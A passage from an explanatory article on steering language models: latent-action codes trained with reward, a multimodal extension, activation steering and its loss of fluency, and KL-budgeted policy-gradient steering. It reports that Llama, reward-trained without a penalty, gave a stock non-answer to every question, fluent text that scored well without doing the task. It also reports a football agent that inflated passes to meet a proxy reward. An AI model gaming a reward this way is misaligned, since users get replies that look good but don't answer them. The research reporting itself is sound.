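| Llama without a penalty against Llama with one | 3.5% |

Removing the penalty made Llama's replies much worse but made little difference to CoLA's. In the academic style, Llama without a penalty replied to every sample question with "As a researcher, I would like to clarify what you mean", even when the user asked it to translate a French sentence, which CoLA did. Llama's replies were good English, so in this case the codes mainly protected CoLA against producing fluent text that scores well without answering the user. The researchers also report repetitive and irrelevant text from Llama in some styles.

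It is less certain that the codes themselves are responsible for this result. CoLA's reward training changes less than a quarter as many weights as Llama's, and the researchers didn't reward-train a version of Llama with equally few trainable weights and no codes. The penalised runs aren't quite equivalent either. Both used a β of 0.01, but CoLA's penalty applies to the choice of codes and Llama's to the choice of tokens. Different codes can lead to the same token, so the same change in text can incur a larger penalty in CoLA than in Llama.

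CoLA also kept more of its general ability than Llama, although the published table lists these models as fine-tuned for each style, with no mention of reward training. Llama's average score on school maths problems (GSM8K) fell from 49.5 to 36.2, while CoLA's fell from 48.8 to 47.7. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed for either. On another maths test, MathQA, adding the codes had lowered CoLA's score by 5.5 points before any fine-tuning, and it stayed about four points below Llama's afterwards.

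### Codes for conversations about pictures

In *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (2026), Li, Lang and colleagues extended CoLA to models that discuss images. They used 128 codes with the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL models and again trained only the planner on reward.

Text paired with pictures is scarce. The researchers had about a billion tokens of it, compared with 627 billion of text alone. Codes learned only from the paired data might not cover enough kinds of conversation. Learning them mostly from plain text might lead the planner to ignore the picture.

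They therefore trained a network to turn the model's activations for a plain text into an estimate of what they would be if the text had a picture. A second network converts the estimate back, and training penalises any difference from the original activations. This check needs no pictures, so the program can run it on the plain text too. Leaving out the plain text lowered the smaller model's average score after GRPO training from 0.893 to 0.865. A score of 1 means a judge model rates its replies as highly as the reference answers.

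The tests covered role-play and personalised conversation, with replies of about 200 tokens.

| Model and measure | Token-level GRPO | GRPO on codes |
|---|---|---|
| 3-billion model, average score | 0.831 | 0.893 |
| 7-billion model, average score | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Average similarity of sampled replies, role-play | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Average similarity of sampled replies, personalised | 0.96 | 0.84 |

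With three other reward-training algorithms included, the codes gave the higher score in 29 of 32 comparisons, and the average gain was about 0.04. The gain was larger for the smaller model, so it may shrink further in models larger than those the researchers tested. The extra step made generating a reply take 13% longer.

Li and colleagues have the judge rate fluency separately, which most work on planners doesn't do. Models from both kinds of training scored well on it, and the codes helped more with harder qualities such as keeping a character's tone. Because the token-level models stayed fluent, these tests can't show whether the codes would prevent a loss of fluency. Li and colleagues also say they don't know what their codes mean, which makes this planner harder to inspect than one that writes its plan in English.

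### Why strong steering makes text incoherent

*Activation steering* is a simpler way to change a frozen model. It adds the same list of numbers, v, at every step:

h ← h + α v

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and α is now the steering strength. One common way to find v is to average the activations for texts that show a quality, such as enthusiasm, and subtract the average for texts that don't.

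Anthropic publicly demonstrated a related technique in May 2024. For a short time, people could talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which the company had strongly increased the activity of an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model kept bringing up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. Its weights were unchanged, but it was no longer very useful as an assistant.

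Greater strength leads to incoherence, possibly because the added vector makes the activations from different texts more alike. If two texts produce activations of equal length in unrelated directions, their similarity is 0, where 1 means identical direction. Adding a vector half as long as the activations, in a third unrelated direction, raises the similarity to 0.2. A vector of equal length raises it to 0.5, and one five times as long raises it to 0.96. At that point, the later layers receive almost the same input whatever the text says, so they have little information about which word should come next.

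In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 mini scored each reply from 0 to 4 on the target quality, instruction following and fluency. As the researchers raised the strength on the Qwen model, the target quality tended to improve, but past a certain range fluency and instruction following dropped noticeably. The harmonic mean of the three scores, which falls sharply if any one of them is low, peaked at moderate strength.

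Some of this loss remained even when the researchers picked the best strength for each target on separate validation questions. With RePS, the strongest steering method they tested, the average combined score was lower than the average score for the target quality in 21 of 27 comparisons. That can happen only if some replies scored lower for fluency or instruction following than for the quality. When the researchers asked for the quality in the prompt instead, with or without examples, the average combined score was not lower in any of 54 comparisons.

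Steering was also poor at precise requests. A broad target might be enthusiasm, a narrower one might be a celebratory style, and an exact one might be the word "hooray". The table shows average combined scores for the Gemma model.

| Method | Broad target | Narrower target | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Difference of averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Learned vector (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
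| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |

Increasing a fixed vector's strength usually didn't fix the cases that required exact wording, even when it damaged the rest of the reply. A fixed vector is therefore a poor substitute for a planner that has to convey a particular price or move.

The harm isn't limited to fixed vectors, since PPLM also made GPT-2 less fluent, although it recalculated its change for every token.

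### Setting the strength from a KL budget

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, learn the vector from reward and calculate its strength from a limit on KL divergence. The vector is

v = average of (G − b) ∇ₕ ln π(action | observation)

where G is the reward that follows an action and b is a baseline. This is nearly the same update as in ordinary reward training, but the gradient is with respect to the activations h instead of the weights. It gives the change in activations that would make well-rewarded actions more probable. The program averages these changes into one vector, which a developer can later scale or remove. If the recordings come from a different policy, an extra factor corrects for the difference.

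For small changes, the KL divergence between the original and steered policies is about ½ α² vᵀFv. The matrix F measures how sensitive the policy's choices are to each direction of change. For a KL budget of ε, the strength is therefore

α = √( 2ε / vᵀFv )

If vᵀFv is 20 and the budget is 0.1 nats, α is 0.1. Doubling the strength would use about four times the budget.

In a small grid world with two routes to a goal, steering with the reward gradient raised the frozen policy's use of the upper route from 43% to 82%. Vectors based on differences between activations had almost no effect. At the fork, the policy receives the same input whichever route it then takes, so its activations are identical and their difference is zero. The reward gradient works there because it depends on the action as well as the activations. In a separate comparison with a KL budget of 0.1 nats, the measured KL was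 0.097.

The budget was less reliable when the researchers combined vectors. They trained three vectors for a chess model, one per tactic, each with a budget of 0.1 nats. Together, the three moved the policy by 0.69 nats. By the formula, three unrelated vectors would total 0.3 nats and three identical ones 0.9, so these overlapped a good deal. The combination improved the model's predictions for all three tactics, but a developer who needs a firm limit would have to rescale the combined vector.

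A KL limit also does not correct a poor reward. In simulated football, a vector trained to increase completed passes raised them from 6 to 30 per match at a KL of 0.12 nats. Attempted passes rose from 13 to 64, so the share completed stayed at about 47%. The team's average goal difference fell from 0.2 to −0.4, though five matches are too few to tell whether its results really got worse.

Poupart and colleagues did not test the method on text, so its effect on fluency is unknown. The budget would be harder to set for text, because small changes add up over a long reply. At 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token reply could end up 20 nats from the original model. The average can also stay low despite rare, severe errors. Suppose steering forced the model to write a word with a probability of one in 10,000 at one position in every hundred, and changed nothing else. The text would have a nonsensical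 word every few sentences, but the average KL would be only 0.09 nats per token, which is within the budget.
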